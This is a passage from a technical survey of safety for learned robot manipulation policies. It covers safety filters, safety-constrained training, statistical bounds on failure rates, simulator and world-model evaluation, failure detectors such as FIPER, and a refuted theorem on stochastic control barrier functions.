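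The number of demonstrations was the same, so the benefit came from variety. On the sponge task, with 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 reached 50% with varied data and 60% with avoidance data, compared with 5% for ordinary data. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When the team trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of rollouts. With obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types or positions, both kinds of varied training outperformed ordinary training by at least 20 percentage points.

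Huang, Chang and colleagues then tested the retrained π0.5 policies on the sponge task without the filter. With familiar obstacles, 80% of rollouts were collision-free after training on varied data and 65% after training on avoidance data. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. The demonstrations taught the policy to finish the task from more places, but it still needed the filter to avoid collisions.

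The perfect collision record with the filter is better than *VLSA*'s own simulation result, where 31% of runs still had collisions. Most of these scenes had a single stationary obstacle, which probably made them easier. They don't show how the method would perform around a moving hand.

### What the coverage proposition proves

The paper also offers a mathematical argument for varied data. It compares three distributions over states: p₀ for the ordinary demonstrations, pᵥ for the added ones, and pₛ for the states the robot visits with the filter on. The distance between two distributions is

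D(p, q) = ∫ |p(s) − q(s)| ds

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. If a share β of the data comes from the added demonstrations, the combined data has distribution (1 − β)p₀ + βpᵥ. By the triangle inequality, its distance from pₛ is at most

(1 − β) · D(p₀, pₛ) + β · D(pᵥ, pₛ)

So if the added demonstrations are closer to pₛ than the ordinary ones, the mixture is also closer than the ordinary ones. For example, if the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 and the added ones at 1.2, then with β = 0.75, as in the experiment, the mixture's distance is at most 1.3.

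The proposition assumes its most important point, that the added demonstrations are closer to the states the filter produces, and the team never measured this. It also treats pₛ as fixed, although a retrained policy proposes different actions, receives different corrections and visits different states. D does not depend on how near two states are. If the filter always pushed the tool 1 cm outside the demonstrated paths, D would be 2, the same as if it pushed the tool a metre away. Finally, better coverage does not imply a particular success rate, and the proposition does not address collisions. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the method than the proposition is.

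### Practising with the filter switched on

A policy that learns by trial and error can train with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Here an action is safe if the robot can still avoid failure forever afterwards.

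A perfect filter does not change how a safe policy behaves, so the best policy found with the filter on must perform at least as well as the best safe policy. It cannot perform better, because every action it executes is safe. The policy has to keep using the same filter after training.

An exact HJ filter is the only filter described so far that is perfect in this sense, and nobody can compute one for an arm that works from camera images. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a learned filter and acknowledges that the theorem does not cover the deployed robot, because its filter is only an approximation.

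Training a policy with its filter on may help in practice even without the theorem. A policy trained without its filter can keep proposing the same unsafe action, so that the robot oscillates as the filter repeatedly overrides it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game with a learned filter on. In simulation, these robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods. Such training is harder to apply to a large policy for a robot arm than imitation is, because it needs a reward and a great many attempts, whereas imitation needs only demonstrations.

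### SafeVLA: a budget for violations

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a VLA to avoid hazards without a filter. Its simulated mobile robot works in homes with tight corners, crowded fragile objects, items balanced on edges, dangerous equipment and obstacles that have left the camera's view. Training counts the safety violations in each episode and, as in RADPO, subtracts an adjustable multiple of that count from the reward to keep the average count below a limit. The paper compares this method with FLaRe, which uses similar training without the penalty.

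| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per episode, FLaRe | Cost per episode, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% | 87% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91% | 93% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61% | 64% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total safety cost fell by 84%. On tasks the robot could not complete, the cost was 2.2 with SafeVLA and 71.7 with FLaRe, so the robot trained with SafeVLA had learned to fail more safely.

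But the limit applies to the average across episodes. The team set it at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 violations per episode for finding an object, so a policy could meet it with 1,000 violations in one episode out of 500 and none in the rest. Oh and colleagues also object to expected-cost limits in general because they can permit rare catastrophes.

The results also depend on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained in plain one-room scenes without the special hazards, the safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. When colours, lighting and materials changed, the average cost rose from 1.9 to 2.9 for finding an object and from 0.4 to 0.9 for picking one up, although they describe safety as highly stable under these changes. The combined task had an average cost of 15.3 when colours changed, so their report that training eliminated episodes with a cost above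 10 cannot be true under every condition. They also ran the policy on a real robot but gave no collision rate.

### PACT: moving the whole distribution

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, retrain diffusion and flow-matching policies without new demonstrations or a task reward. An engineer writes a cost c for each hazard, such as poking an object with the gripper or approaching it at a bad angle. The target is a new distribution of actions:

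new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λc)

The policy practises in simulation, and training shifts its noise estimates so that denoising leads to cheaper actions:

target noise = old noise estimate + w · ∇c

(The paper prints a minus sign, which would raise the cost under its own definition of the noise.) This is the guidance described earlier, except that the push is learned by the network during training rather than computed at run time. The weight w increases in small steps. When the team applied the full push at once, the policy lost its ability to do its tasks.

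They tested four policies on seven simulated tasks for two-armed robots. A rollout counts as safe if it meets every constraint.

| Policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D diffusion policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Success and safety rose together, partly because the constraints describe good technique. For example, a gripper that pokes a bottle is also likely to drop it. On four real tasks, including fitting a part to a graphics card, the safe rate rose by 36%. After training, more than a third of simulated rollouts still broke a constraint. π0.5 succeeded in 92% of its block-stacking rollouts but was safe in only 30%.

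Even perfect training would leave some risk, because e^(−λc) is never zero. Suppose half of the old policy's chunks are unsafe, each with λc = 5. The new policy would then choose an unsafe chunk about 0.7% of the time. Over 100 independent chunks, the chance of choosing at least one unsafe chunk would be 49%.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues also present a theorem that the average cost never rises from one training round to the next. Their proof compares the old and new policies only in states that the old policy visited. The new policy will visit other states, where its cost could be higher, so the proof doesn't account for the distribution shift that makes filtered policies fail. The team itself describes the method as risk reduction rather than a formal guarantee.

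### Is training a substitute for a filter?

One argument for training is that the finished policy needs no extra computation or sensors. Doing without a shield like PACS saves little computation, but doing without a filter that has to find obstacles in camera images saves much more. Removing the sensors that track people would also save money, but the worst-case guarantee depends on their measurements.

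Another argument for training is that it can handle hazards that are hard to write as formulas. SafeVLA and PACT support this only in part, because engineers still wrote rules or cost functions for both. Those are easier to evaluate in a simulator, which supplies the exact position of every object. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) goes further by having a vision-language model score each image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The scores are calibrated with one label per episode, safe or unsafe. Each training example then teaches the task if the state seems safe according to a learned safety value, and recovery if it doesn't. Across five test environments, the cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA. The same approach could in principle teach a robot about sponges and hot pans, but the robot's safety would depend on the vision-language model's judgement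 of the images.

Relying on training is harder to justify for hazards that can injure someone. *VLSA* argues that a training penalty only discourages violations, and nothing enforces the limit when the robot runs. None of these methods bounds the collision rate in a new kitchen, and the tests with the filter switched off show that learned avoidance can fail quickly when the obstacles change. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on safety costs predicted by a learned video model. This avoids real collisions during training, but like a latent safety filter, the policy inherits the mistakes of the learned model it depends on.

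### Choosing a method and reading the logs

Braking on the path is the best choice for hazards that usually move away, such as the cook's hand. It requires no retraining if the policy's inputs during slow motion resemble its training data. When something stationary blocks the path, the logs record long stops at the same place, repeated rejections of the same path, and no violations.

When the obstacle is a stationary bottle, engineers should combine steering with demonstrations that approach the task along several paths. The warning signs in this case are a perfect safety record with little progress, corrections that alternate in direction, and long delays after a correction ends. On the sponge task, π0.5 with ordinary data scored 0.13 out of 1 for progress with the filter and 0.38 without it. Römer and colleagues found that a policy usually took a few seconds to recover after their barrier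 filter pushed it off its path.

Safety training is most useful for hazards that no filter covers, and for getting the policy to propose dangerous actions less often. An engineer can check the second benefit by logging how often the filter changes an action. If that rate rises in a new room, the training probably doesn't cover that room, even if the filter has prevented every collision so far.

A low safety cost can also mean that the robot stopped before finishing its task. In one simulated search for an apple, Nguyen and colleagues compared their method of choosing actions with two others, all using the same policy. Their method, which tries alternatives when progress stalls, reached the apple with a cost of 11. Ordinary sampling failed with a cost of 23, and a method that favoured locally safe actions ended the episode early with a cost of 3. The method that ended early would rank first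 on cost alone, so the logs need to record task success and episode length with every safety score.

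## Bounding failure rates from trials and detecting failures during operation

Many of the experiments described so far report a count of violations, such as none in 30 rollouts. These counts are the main evidence of safety for a policy without a proof, but they establish little. Even a well-established failure rate can't be used to predict which rollout will fail, so engineers also build detectors that monitor the policy while it runs.

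### What a series of clean trials shows

Suppose a policy violates a constraint in a fraction p of its rollouts, and the rollouts are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean series, an engineer can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

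p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean rollouts | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a policy completes n independent trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is close to 3/n for large n. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) notes that tests of robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. After 30 trials without a violation, the true rate could still be 9.5%. At that rate, a kitchen robot that did 50 tasks a day would average nearly five violations a day.

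If some trials fail, the upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) uses this rule to certify planned motions from simulated rollouts. Chi and colleagues' robot pushed the T-shaped block successfully in 19 of 20 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 21.6% on its failure rate.

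The braking shield PACS had no violations in 30 rollouts of its sorting task. On their own, these trials show only that the violation rate is probably below 9.5%. The much stronger claim for PACS comes from its proof, and the trials help check that the real system matches the proof's assumptions.

Trials can't establish every assumption either, such as the kitchen shield's assumption that the reaction delay is at most 0.1 s. If an engineer times 2,995 independent reactions and none takes longer, up to 0.1% of reactions could still be late. A shield that runs 1,000 checks a second could then have one late check every second.

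Suppose a robot operates continuously and dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no such failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which equals 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a level typical of the safety standards discussed in a later section, therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. That is about 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or almost three and a half years for a fleet of 100, without a change to the software.

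Engineers can learn more from each trial by testing difficult situations more often than they occur in use. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies this technique, importance sampling, to a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 rollouts. Ordinary sampling would need about 2,800 rollouts to produce one failure. Importance sampling weights each result by the situation's frequency in use divided by its frequency in testing. For example, if someone reaches across the counter in 1% of real tasks and 50% of test rollouts, a violation in such a rollout counts as 0.02 violations. But if people reach across in 5% of real tasks, the estimate for these violations is one-fifth of what it should be.

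### What invalidates the bound

The bound applies to one fixed policy, tested under the conditions in which it will operate. Completing 300 laboratory rollouts without a failure doesn't bound the failure rate in a kitchen with different lighting, objects and people. Retraining the weights, changing the number of denoising steps or changing the length of the executed action chunk creates a new policy, so the count has to start again.

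The formula is also valid only for independent trials. Suppose an engineer runs 20 rollouts, five from each of four table layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the robot fails. These rollouts contain as much information as four independent trials, for which the bound is 53% instead of 13.9%.

Choosing a policy with the test data also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose an engineer tests ten versions of a policy 20 times each, and every version has a true failure rate of 13.9%. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing its trials without a failure, so there is a 40% chance that at least one does. The engineer can either test the chosen version again on new trials or divide the 5% error allowance by ten. The second option gives a bound that holds for all ten versions at once, but 20 trials without a failure then show only that the failure rate is below 23.3%.

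Restarting the count after each failure has a similar effect. A policy with a failure rate of 13.9% will eventually complete 20 rollouts in a row without a failure, after about 137 rollouts on average. A certifier therefore needs the complete log of rollouts, including those before the last restart.

### Tests that can stop early

Engineers often want to check the results after each trial and stop once they are clear. This invalidates the guarantee of an ordinary statistical test, because each extra check is another chance to get a convincing result by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, point out that adding trials after an inconclusive test causes the same problem. Their method, STEP, compares the success rates of two policies using stopping rules set in advance, which keep the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy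 better below a chosen level. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues extended this approach to partial scores, such as 0.5 for grasping an object but failing to place it. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the total:

X ← X · (1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score))

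The test sets ξ between 0 and 1 using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore check X after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight consecutive pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. On existing data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated rollouts, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance.

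Ranking several policies requires many comparisons, each with its own chance of error. *AnyRank* (2026) shifts the allowed error between comparisons as results arrive, which wastes less of it than dividing it equally. These tests help a developer choose between policies, but the better policy may still be dangerous.

### Measuring how close each rollout came to a violation

A count of violations treats a tool that passed 1 cm from a hand the same as one that stayed 20 cm away. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use these distances in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, an early work on verifying risk from recorded trajectories. For each trajectory, they compute a robustness value, the smallest safety margin at any moment, which is negative if the system violated the constraint. For more complicated requirements, they compute the value from a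 formula in signal temporal logic.

They then estimate the risk from the distribution of these values, using measures such as value-at-risk (the loss that a chosen share of rollouts stays below) and conditional value-at-risk (the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%). They also compute an upper bound on the risk that holds with high confidence over the sampled data. These measures let a certifier distinguish two policies with no recorded failures if one regularly comes within a centimetre of a collision.

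They also examine how the risk changes when a controller moves from a simplified model to the real system. If every real trajectory stays within 3 cm of its simulated counterpart, a simulated clearance of 10 cm from a stationary wall means at least 7 cm in reality. They derive the limit on this gap mathematically for some systems, from how quickly small disturbances can grow, and estimate it for others from trajectories of the model and the real system. Their examples are a small racing car in a corridor and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The correction depends on the assumed limit being right, which is hard to justify for contact, where a difference of a millimetre can make an object slip out of the gripper.

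### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated rollouts cost little, but their failure rate can differ from the real one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measure this difference. Their method, SureSim, runs some scenes both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. The estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired scenes

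For example, if the simulator gives an average score of 0.90 and the real robot scores 0.08 lower on the paired scenes, the estimate is 0.82. The method then computes a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of pairs.

The team tested a diffusion policy on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. By the team's measure of savings, reaching the same width without a simulator would have taken over 25% more effort in real trials. For a fine-tuned π0, the saving was over 20% when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59. With an easier set of starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

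The theorem requires the extra simulated scenes to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In these experiments, the condition held only approximately because the extra objects came from a separate digital library, although the team removed objects unlike the real ones.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without pairing simulated trials with real ones. For each possible value μ of the true average score, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against μ before each real trial. A trial with score y and stake λ multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ). If μ is correct, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rejects each μ whose gambler reaches that level. The remaining values form the confidence interval.

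The simulators only help to choose the stakes, and simulators that predict the real results well gain more influence over that choice. Since only real trials change the wealth, a bad simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. Chen and Weng note that an earlier method by Vincent and colleagues assumes a limit on the simulator's error and loses its guarantee if that limit is wrong. Chen and Weng's intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. Many of the "simulators" in these tests were simple probability distributions rather than physical models of the robot.

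These savings do not extend to rare dangerous failures. Suppose y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Because the gambler's wealth must stay positive even after a violation, a clean trial can multiply it by at most 1/(1 − μ). After n clean trials, the wealth can reach 20 only if (1 − μ)ⁿ is 0.05 or less, which is the same condition as in the zero-failure bound. With this method, even a perfect simulator therefore cannot bring the bound for 20 clean rollouts below 13.9%. SureSim has the same limitation. The real robot might fail in a tenth of the scenes where the simulator shows success, and 20 paired trials would miss this 12% of the time.

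### Testing in a generated video

Building a physical simulation of every kitchen takes a lot of work. A video world model instead generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy responds to the generated images, and a person or another model judges whether the rollout succeeded.

The published results differ greatly. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between scores from its world model and scores from real robots. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other world models on simulated and real tasks. On 20 simulated two-armed tasks, the best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with the reference simulator's, and the worst model's had −0.307. Running the reference simulator twice gave 0.942. The two papers used different models, tasks and policies, so they don't directly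 contradict each other. But even a high correlation is of limited use for safety, because it would stay the same if the world model overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced how the policies failed. The models' rates of planning and execution errors were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The differences they showed between policies in where failures occurred had almost no correlation with those in the reference (at most 0.095). In one block-ranking task, 66% of the reference rollouts failed while grasping the small block, but one model predicted 6% and showed most failures when the robot placed the block. An engineer who trusted that model would try to fix placing instead of grasping.

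The most worrying result for a certifier is that the world models underestimated the effect of small scene changes in 400 of 420 comparisons. The team had chosen 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. In one case, turning a bottle by 20° reduced the actual success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

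Better training can reduce this optimism. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline world model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, which raised the apparent success rates of weak policies most. Its improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to the training data for the same purpose. Neither method bounds the remaining error, so a certifier who uses a world model still needs real trials and a method such as SureSim to correct the model's estimates.

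### Searching for failures on purpose

Red-teaming looks for conditions that make a policy fail. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of objects and finds severe failures in grasping, inserting parts and opening drawers. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) predicts, before anyone runs the robot, how much a diffusion policy's performance will drop when lighting, distracting objects or object positions change. Over 500 real trials in twelve altered conditions, its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by less than 19 percentage points on average. Collecting more demonstrations in the conditions where it predicted the worst performance improved performance by a factor of two to seven.

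World models also allow tests that would be too dangerous with a real person. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) edits images of a tabletop to add hazards. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly moved towards the block and touched a human hand. The team then repeated such scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour again.

A failure found this way is useful even if the world model is inaccurate, because engineers can confirm it with a dummy hand. A search that finds nothing is much less informative, especially when the model tends to understate failures. Because the search is designed to select unusual conditions, its results would need to be weighted, as in importance sampling, before being used in the failure-rate formula.

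### How FIPER predicts a failure

FIPER, the alarm mentioned in the opening section, looks for two warning signs, unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. Each time the policy plans a new chunk, FIPER does the following:

1. It passes the camera images through the policy's own encoder and then through two further networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other has learned to copy its output on successful rollouts. The copy is accurate for familiar observations and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the distance between the two outputs measures unfamiliarity.
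2. It samples a batch of action chunks, between 30 and 256 in the experiments. For each future step, it sorts the planned positions into small boxes and computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in a box. It adds these values over the chunk.
3. It adds each score over a window of recent planning steps, so that a single odd image has little effect.
4. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

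Entropy works better than variance for policies with several good options. If half of 32 samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, in two tight groups, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. If every sample falls in a different box, the entropy is 5 bits, and the policy probably has no clear plan.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues set the thresholds using successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The simplest version sets a constant threshold by applying the conformal ranking method described earlier to the highest score from each rollout. A second version calibrates a band around the average score over the course of a rollout. A more sensitive version sets a separate threshold for each moment, but it loses the guarantee because the score has many opportunities to exceed the threshold by chance during a rollout.

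FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). The results below are averages over the five tasks. The alarm time covers only failures that FIPER detected and is given as a share of the task's time limit.

| Threshold | Bound on false alarms | Failures detected | Successes flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
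| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate for each moment | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The paper's main results use the last row, which has no guarantee. Their balanced accuracy is 78%, compared with 50% for a detector that always raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that trigger no alarm.

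The alarm time does not measure how many seconds remain before an accident. In the pretzel task, for instance, a rollout counted as a failure if the robot had not finished within 70 planning steps. An alarm at step 23 is early compared with that limit, but the robot may already have ruined the pretzel.

### Comparison with Sentinel and FAIL-Detect

Sentinel, by Agia and colleagues, checks whether a policy keeps to its plan. Consecutive action chunks overlap in time, and Sentinel's STAC score rises when they differ over the shared period. Sentinel sums this score over the rollout and also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, uses only the observations. It trains a flow-matching model on image features and runs the flow backwards, which maps unusual features to unlikely noise values.

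Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared FIPER with their own implementations of the STAC score and FAIL-Detect's flow-based score. FIPER had the highest accuracy (78%, against 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 68% for STAC) and the earliest average alarm time (30%, against 35% and 42%), although FAIL-Detect's score was slightly more accurate on the sorting task. STAC often gave false alarms when a policy with several good options settled on one, because the new chunks then differed sharply from the old ones.

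The team left Sentinel's vision-language model out of the comparison because they considered it too slow for early warnings. They also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the test tasks. This is the tuning problem described above, so all the detectors may do worse on a new task.

### Why a calibrated alarm can still miss failures

Because FIPER's thresholds come only from successful rollouts, its bound covers false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy this bound. In the table, the two versions with a guarantee missed 41% and 28% of failures.

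Even the bound on false alarms has conditions. The team aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the two versions with guarantees flagged 13% and 16% of successful rollouts. Most test rollouts used altered objects or starting positions, which the bound does not cover. The experiments also used the same rollouts for training and calibration, but the proof requires separate sets. With only 10 calibration rollouts, the ranking method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

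Bounding a detector's miss rate requires examples of failures. If a detector catches all of 59 independent failures, its miss rate is below 5% at 95% confidence, by the same formula as before. The bound covers only failures like those in the sample. Researchers can collect examples of dropped blocks but not of injuries, which is why FIPER does not use failure data.

False alarms also matter more as the policy improves. Suppose 5% of rollouts fail and the detector performs as in the last row of the table. In 1,000 rollouts, it would flag about 46 failures and 330 successes, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. People who work beside such a robot may soon start to ignore the alarms.

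### What the robot can do after an alarm

A detector may react too late for the arm to plan a safe stop, so the arm needs a stopping motion that a shield has already verified. In the kitchen example, the shield has to protect the person's hand whether or not the alarm sounds. The detector is more useful for failures that the shield doesn't cover, such as a slipping bottle or a policy that keeps missing the pan.

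Stopping can also cause harm. If an arm freezes while holding a pan over a lit burner, the food keeps heating. For each task, an engineer has to decide in advance whether the robot should hold its position, put the object down or turn off the appliance, and then verify that response too. If waiting is safe, the robot can ask a person for help.

Some methods try to recover from errors automatically. *REACH* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an error detector to find unusual sequences of past behaviour. Its diffusion policy then treats these sequences as negative prompts, examples that the denoising process steers away from. The researchers report better task performance in simulation and on real robots.

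*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses a consistency score like Sentinel's to decide when to query vision-language models. One model chooses among motions sampled from the policy, and another selects a recovery motion from a fixed list. The system combines the two motions into a target and guides the denoising towards it. On four simulated tasks, this raised π0's average success rate from 72.2% to 76.2%.

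Neither method guarantees that the recovery motion is safe. Guidance can still produce a chunk that enters an obstacle (see the section on sampling), so the new chunk must pass the same shield as any other chunk. Adding a recovery method also changes the controller, so trials run without it no longer count towards the bound on the controller's failure rate.

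## How published guarantees for learned controllers have failed

Even a controller with a proof of safety needs trials, because several published guarantees have turned out to be wrong or to cover less than readers assumed. One theorem was false. Other proofs were correct but covered only single decisions, not whole encounters, or assumed exact arithmetic, although real computers round. Most of these cases involve aircraft, image classifiers or small mathematical systems. Guarantees for generative robot policies rely on the same kinds of argument, so a certifier can check them for the same errors.

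### A false theorem about random disturbances

The invariance proof for a control barrier function assumes an exact model, but vibration and friction push a real arm slightly off its commanded motion. Engineers often model such disturbances as Brownian motion, which adds a fresh random push at every instant:

dx = u dt + σ dW

Here u dt is the movement commanded during a very short time dt, dW is a Gaussian random number with variance dt, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Over t seconds, the noise alone typically moves x by about σ√t.

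Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended barrier functions to systems with this kind of noise. The command u has to satisfy

∇h · (f + gu) + ½ tr(σᵀ ∇²h σ) ≥ −h

The left-hand side is the average rate at which h changes. Its second term contains the second derivatives of h because random pushes shift the average of a curved function. According to the theorem, a system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition stays there forever with probability one. The theorem was attractive because a filter could enforce the condition with an ordinary QP and moderate commands. Clark simulated several agents avoiding one another, and the results seemed to support the theorem.

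*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that the theorem is false. Its counterexample has no controller. The state x follows Brownian motion, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the barrier function is h = x. The theorem's condition becomes 0 ≥ −x, which is true whenever x is positive, yet Brownian motion eventually goes below zero.

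Adding a controller does not rescue the theorem. Suppose x is a tool's distance from an obstacle and the command is u = −x, the fastest approach that the condition allows. Without noise, the distance shrinks as e^(−t) and never reaches zero. With noise, a tool that has reached zero is equally likely to be on either side at any later time. The chance that it has crossed by time t is therefore twice the chance that it is below zero at time t:

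P(crossed by t) = 2Φ(−x₀e^(−t)/s), where s = σ√((1 − e^(−2t))/2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and x₀ is the starting distance. For a tool that starts 0.3 m away, with σ = 0.1 m per square root of a second, the chance of crossing is 9% after one second, 56% after two and 98% after five. The chance approaches 100% as t grows. Weaker noise only delays the crossing. With σ ten times smaller, the chance is still 44% after four seconds.

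The proof fails in an induction over the times when h crosses a small level. It shows that an inequality holds between each crossing and the next, and concludes that the inequality holds for all time. But a Brownian path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. All the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, and the induction doesn't establish the inequality for any later time.

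Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) had already noticed, in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, that the theorem contradicted another published result. Their example was a controller much like u = −x, which satisfied the condition but had a non-zero chance of leaving the safe set. At least five other papers had relied on the theorem before it was refuted. Clark had used the same induction for a second theorem, about a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. That theorem is true, and So and colleagues proved it a different way.

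### Why the corrected condition can require unlimited speed

So and colleagues derived a corrected condition from the theorem that survived. If m is the average rate at which h changes and s is now the strength of the noise in h, the command has to satisfy

m − s²/h ≥ −h² · α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term s²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero. In the example above with σ = 0.1, the tool has to retreat at about 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm from the obstacle, 1 m/s at 1 cm and 10 m/s at 1 mm. The kitchen arm's top speed is 1 m/s, so it cannot satisfy the condition at distances much below 1 cm.

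Even with unlimited speed, a system can reach the edge of its safe set if its retreat speed grows too slowly near the edge. With constant noise, growth of only 1/√h is too slow, as So and colleagues proved. A speed of σ²/(2h) or more keeps the system from reaching the edge. A robot with limited motors and this kind of noise therefore has some chance of leaving its safe set, whatever its controller does. Nishimura and Hoshino note one general exception, when the noise disappears at the edge.

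One alternative is to claim less. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, bound the probability of staying safe for a limited time. If the average rate of change of h is at least −kh, and h never exceeds c, the chance of staying safe for T seconds is at least

(h at the start / c) · e^(−kT)

The published exponent has c instead of k, but only k gives consistent units. With h = 0.3 m at the start, c = 1 m and k = 1 per second, the bound is 11% for one second and about 0.001% for ten. A stricter filter that never lets h fall on average has k = 0, and its bound stays at 30% for any finite time. These bounds are valid but far too weak for the kitchen claim. It is usually more practical to assume a maximum disturbance and add it to the safety margin, as the braking shields do with tracking error. The guarantee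 then depends on the actual disturbance staying within that maximum.

### Are diffusion samplers affected?

The safety proofs for the samplers described earlier do not depend on the refuted theorem, although some of these samplers combine barrier conditions with Gaussian noise. SafeDiffuser and the method with constricting barrier functions correct each move after drawing its noise, and SafeFlowMatcher adds no noise during sampling.

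If a sampler corrects a move before adding noise, the noise can push a waypoint into an obstacle. For example, if the correction leaves a waypoint 1 cm outside a flat wall and the sampler then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the waypoint will end up inside the wall about 16% of the time.

A filter between a generative policy and the motors also acts after the policy has sampled its noise. The false theorem concerned only disturbances that come after the filter acts, such as vibration and slipping.

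### Learned certificates that fail at a corner

A barrier certificate is a function h that proves a system safe under a fixed controller. The set where h is zero or positive must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and the system must never leave that set. Engineers increasingly train neural networks to serve as h. Training checks these conditions only at sampled states, so the trained network can violate them elsewhere.

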